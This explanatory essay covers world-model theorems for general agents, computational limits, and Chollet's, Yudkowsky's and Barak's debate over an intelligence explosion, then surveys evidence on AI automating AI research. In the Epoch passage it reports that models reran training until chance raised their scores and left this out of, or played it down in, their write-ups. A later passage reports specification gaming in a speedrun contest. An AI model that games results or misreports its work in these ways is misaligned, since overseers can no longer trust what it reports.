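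Two numbers describe how competent the agent is. The goal depth, n, is the largest number of sub-goals a goal can have if the agent is to handle it. The cleaning goal has a depth of three. The failure rate, d, is the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of success may fall short of the best possible agent's. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 achieves it at least 60% of the time.

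The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a hob's ignition button lights the gas 70% of the time, and a robot must press it ten times. A researcher gives the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways, with "at most r lightings" or "more than r lightings", and the robot's first action commits it to one of them. When r is 6, "more than six" is the better choice, with a 65% chance. When r is 7, "at most seven" is better, with a 62% chance. A competent robot therefore changes sides between 6 and 7, and the researcher can infer that the button works about seven times in ten. The robot could not have changed sides in the right place, for this and every other button, unless its behaviour reflected how the buttons really work. By repeating the procedure for every action in every state, the researcher can recover a model of the whole environment, with an error of at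 most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-d)}}$$

- P is the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state.
- P̂ is the researcher's estimate of P from the agent's choices.

| True probability, P | Failure rate, d | Goal depth, n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 51 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5,001 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 501 | 0.1 |
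| 0.01 | 0 | 51 | 0.02 |

The agent in the third row achieves goals only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but it must contain a fairly accurate model because its goals are so long. In the last row, the error can be twice the probability, so the agent's model may not distinguish a one-in-a-hundred event from one that never happens, which could matter a great deal if the event is a gas leak.

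Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that agents whose goals are all one step away need no such model, since an agent can choose the action most likely to work without knowing how likely it is to work.

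They conclude that an agent can't become general without learning a world model. This partly supports LeCun and his co-authors' emphasis on world models. The theorem establishes that the agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. A network can also acquire a world model in training even if nobody designed it to have one, so engineers can't use the theorem to choose a design.

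Richens and colleagues show that an agent can't be more general than its knowledge of the world allows. Their test environment already had 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities to learn. A kitchen with 30 doors and drawers, each open or shut, has more than a billion states, so an agent can't learn about each state separately and has to assume that most drawers work alike. When an agent can't learn the rules well enough in advance, they expect that it will have to learn as it acts, which it can do only as fast as the environment responds.

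### Hidden facts and changed conditions

The theorem covers only a single, unchanging environment that the agent can observe in full. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the approach to agents that see only part of their environment, act partly at random and need to do well only on average. Suppose two robots are looking at identical closed oven doors, but one put a soufflé in two minutes ago and the other put one in 20 minutes ago. To do well, the robots need memories that distinguish these situations, because the same action will have different results. Nayebi proved that an agent must have this kind of memory to perform well on average. Good performance no longer guarantees that a researcher could recover the environment's underlying rules, because different hidden rules can produce the same observations. Nayebi also points out that no theorem can show that an agent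 must learn a distinction its goals never test.

An agent that would still choose well after any change to its environment must have learned what causes what. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved this in *Robust agents learn causal world models* for an agent that makes one decision, such as judging how ill a patient is, and is told what has changed but gets no chance to practise. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a particular treatment. She can't experiment on them, so she needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. If her decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, her causal knowledge may be slightly wrong too.

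Coping with a changed environment takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old one. Many electric hobs have a warning light that comes on when a ring is hot. In a kitchen where the light always works, knowing that light and heat go together is enough for a robot to achieve any goal. Now suppose the bulb has failed and someone tells the robot. If it has learned that heat causes the light, it will still treat the ring as hot, but if it has learned that the light causes the heat, it will expect a cold ring.

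Watching the working hob would not usually settle which of these is true. A learner generally has to intervene, for example by removing the bulb, read about what happened when somebody else intervened, or make some further assumption. This limits how well an agent can cope with change at the first attempt. The limit on general agents is less severe, because the theorem applies to agents that succeed after changes to every relevant part of the environment. An agent that meets only some of those changes needs less causal knowledge, and an agent with time to practise can find out what it is missing.

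### Problems that cost too much to compute

Even perfect knowledge of the rules doesn't guarantee success. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A child can learn the method, but with 64 discs the shortest solution has 2<sup>64</sup> − 1 moves, which would take about 585 billion years at one move a second.

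Finding a plan can also take a lot of computation. A delivery van with 20 stops can visit them in about 2.4 quintillion different orders, and each extra stop multiplies that number. Yet delivery companies use software that quickly finds routes close to the best one, because on a real map the next stop should usually be a nearby one. Planning is intractable in the worst case, as Goldfeder and colleagues point out, but people and robots can often accept a plan that is good but not optimal.

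Cryptographers deliberately create problems without patterns that would help solve them. A secure hash function turns a text into a string of, say, 256 bits, and someone who has just the string can find a matching text only by guessing. At a billion billion guesses a second, trying 2<sup>256</sup> possibilities would take more than 10<sup>51</sup> years. A slip of paper with the original text on it gives the answer immediately. The slip does better on this one problem than the most general intelligence possible, but only because someone wrote the answer on it beforehand.

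Armstrong argues similarly against human generality in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, noting that people would be hopeless at predicting what a randomly chosen complicated program will do. Wei Dai replied that nothing with limited computing power could predict that. The reply is right, and it applies to the hash too. These problems show that even a very advanced AI couldn't do some things, but they don't show that its range would be anywhere near as small as ours.

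### Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

Chollet's 2017 essay puts the limit somewhere else. He wrote that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck" to intelligence. On this view, a better brain achieves little unless its body, surroundings and culture improve too, just as a factory doesn't produce more because someone speeds up the conveyor belt. He offered two kinds of evidence:

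- **Exceptional people.** If the brain were the limit, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable, and would take over the world. They mostly live fairly ordinary lives.
- **The history of science.** Scientists have used each discovery to make the next, so science already improves itself. Chollet thinks its progress has nevertheless been roughly linear, because each advance runs into new obstacles.

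In an interview transcribed in AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, Chollet accepted that recursive self-improvement is real, but said that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, shows how strong this effect can be:

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

- s is the share of the original time spent on the part that becomes faster.
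- k is how many times as fast that part becomes.

Suppose that AI researchers spend 80% of their time thinking and writing code, and 20% waiting for experiments. If an AI does the thinking and coding 1,000 times as fast, the whole project goes only about five times as fast. Chollet is therefore right that bottlenecks limit overall speed. But this calculation is no reason to expect the slow part to be large, and people can sometimes find ways around it.

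### Replies from Yudkowsky and Barak

In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky objected that needing some experience isn't the same as needing a lot. He also proposed testing any argument that AI can't greatly surpass people by asking why it wouldn't also rule out people greatly surpassing chimpanzees. People have reached the Moon, even though the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets.

The same reasoning weakens Chollet's evidence from exceptional people. Yudkowsky points out that Einstein's brain was not 100 times as large as other people's, nor 10,000 times as fast. All human brains have nearly the same design, so we can learn little from the careers of the cleverest people about what a very different mind could do. This reply is convincing, but the chimpanzee comparison is less informative about speed, because people with brains like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone built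 a rocket.

Yudkowsky guesses that AI progress would become perhaps 50 times as fast if AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times as fast and they could use computers but do no new physics or biology experiments. Under Amdahl's law, this would require thinking to take up about 98% of current AI research time. He allows for some adjustment, since fast researchers would choose smaller experiments that finish sooner. But his estimate is an intuition, and a researcher who waits days for a model to train might guess a much smaller speedup.

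Chollet and Yudkowsky also disagreed about history. Chollet wrote that no complex real-world system keeps growing by a constant factor, and Yudkowsky pointed to the world economy as an obvious counterexample. Yudkowsky is right, but an economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, which is too slow to call an explosion. He broadly agreed with Chollet that recent scientific progress had been linear, but he blamed human bureaucracies and thought a single unified agent would avoid the problem. He left the case for this to a longer discussion.

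The computer scientist Boaz Barak took a position between them in a 2017 blog post. He agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone seldom explains why a person has great influence. But he thought scientific progress had been accelerating, because scientists use its results to make more progress. Quantum physics helped people build better computers, and computer simulations now help physicists. He thought even a simulated population of average people would speed up discovery if it were large and fast enough, though he expected further acceleration to come mainly from better tools, not from simulating people or geniuses. On his account, progress would keep accelerating across a whole civilisation, without any one machine suddenly becoming far more capable than everyone else.

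### Can AI invent new ways to train AI?

An intelligence explosion would require AI to find better ways of making AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of this by Epoch AI. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time, about four months on one processor, to invent a technique for post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text. The models had no internet access. For comparison, Epoch used a recent technique from human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither Claude nor GPT had seen this technique.

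By a generous assessment, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, or 15% after adjusting for the fact that it slowed training. Fable 5's technique gave no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the results. Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

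The human paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human technique, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. Neither fully solved the task, so they had difficulty carrying out a good idea as well as coming up with one.

The test involved only one invention, and Epoch compared the models with a human technique that had already proved successful. Most ideas that human researchers try don't work, so a typical researcher with the same budget might also have fallen well short of that technique. The result shows that these models couldn't reliably make an advance of this size, but it doesn't show that they were worse than most people in the field.

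Other tests suggest that AI is better at improving its score on a fixed measure than at finding a new approach. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable 5 set a record in a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible, though the model also exploited loopholes in the task. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* ("How does AI teach itself?"), describes an agent from the startup Weco that spent eight days rewriting another agent's code. The rewritten agent beat a version that human engineers had tuned for two years, but people still chose the goal, the tests and the budget.

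The AI company Prime Intellect ran a similar comparison of research agents in 2026 and found large differences between models at every stage, from choosing experiments to interpreting noisy results. No run produced a fundamentally new method. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes a system that wrote a whole research paper. The paper passed the first round of review at a conference workshop, which is a modest standard because the workshop accepts 70% of submissions.

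These results count against both an imminent intelligence explosion and part of Chollet's explanation for why there won't be one. In Epoch's test, the human researchers' technique shows that a much larger improvement was possible. Unless those researchers needed far more computing power than the models had, the models' own ideas and judgement held them back. A more capable model could have done better in the same environment, so the environment was not yet the main limit.

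### What sets the pace?

AI progress as a whole has not been linear, at least on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the acceleration starting in April 2024. This supports Barak better than Chollet. The acceleration doesn't show that AI was improving itself, because it roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and developers' growing use of reinforcement learning.

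Whether a cleverer AI could speed up progress further depends partly on how much of that progress comes from ideas rather than larger computers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that better software reduces the computing a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates this gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 36 days to train today would take one day on the same computer in two years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a gain of 16 to 60 times a year, compared with about three times in an earlier study. The higher estimate measures how much less computing developers need each year to match a level that others have already reached, which may be easier than getting there first.

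Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this kind of algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. An AI with better ideas could therefore make a large difference without much larger training runs. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to find out which ideas work, so it could become the next bottleneck if AI produces ideas much faster than anyone can test them.

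AI companies have already handed much of their routine work to AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol did the post-training from a fairly vague instruction. It also reports that, according to Anthropic, people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction, but AI can't yet design its successor without human help.

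Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports an independent finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The finding is from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, had access to confidential information, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the acceleration came from AI. It would help if companies published how much of their research AI performs and how they divide up their computing power, as Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes.

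Doubling in one year is very fast for most industries, and Chollet's bottlenecks would allow it. Under Amdahl's law, a project doubles in speed if half of the work becomes instantaneous and the other half takes as long as before. Further speedup depends on whether the slow half shrinks. If new models learn to choose experiments and judge results well, the rate could rise much further before computing power limits it. Otherwise, people will remain the bottleneck.

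Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they argue that changes in people and organisations will do more than capability to set the pace of AI's effects outside the laboratory. For example, an AI might design a drug in a day, but doctors would still have to give it to patients and wait to see what happens, and regulators would have to decide what evidence is enough.

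This is the best version of Chollet's argument, because it concerns bottlenecks that a better AI can't remove just by thinking. But it is about the use of AI across society, and doesn't imply a limit on how capable an AI could become inside a company that trains it on problems a computer can check. Institutions can also change, especially if slow ones lose money or wars to fast ones.

### Danger without full generality

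A bottleneck can slow an agent down without making it safe. Yudkowsky calls the opposite assumption "bounded, therefore harmless", and compares it to taking comfort in the fact that a supernova isn't infinitely hot. Armstrong suggests that the most dangerous AI might have minimal general ability and one overwhelming strength. A commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* gave the example of a system good only at designing viruses or weapons. Another pointed out that a person using such a system can supply the general ability it lacks.

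General agents are still more worrying in one respect, because they can look for another approach when one fails, while a narrow agent may have only one method. People might also be able to stop a narrow agent by exploiting something it does badly, as one commenter suggested for an AI that could run factories but was poor at mining and research. But they would have to notice the danger and find the weakness before the agent had done much harm.
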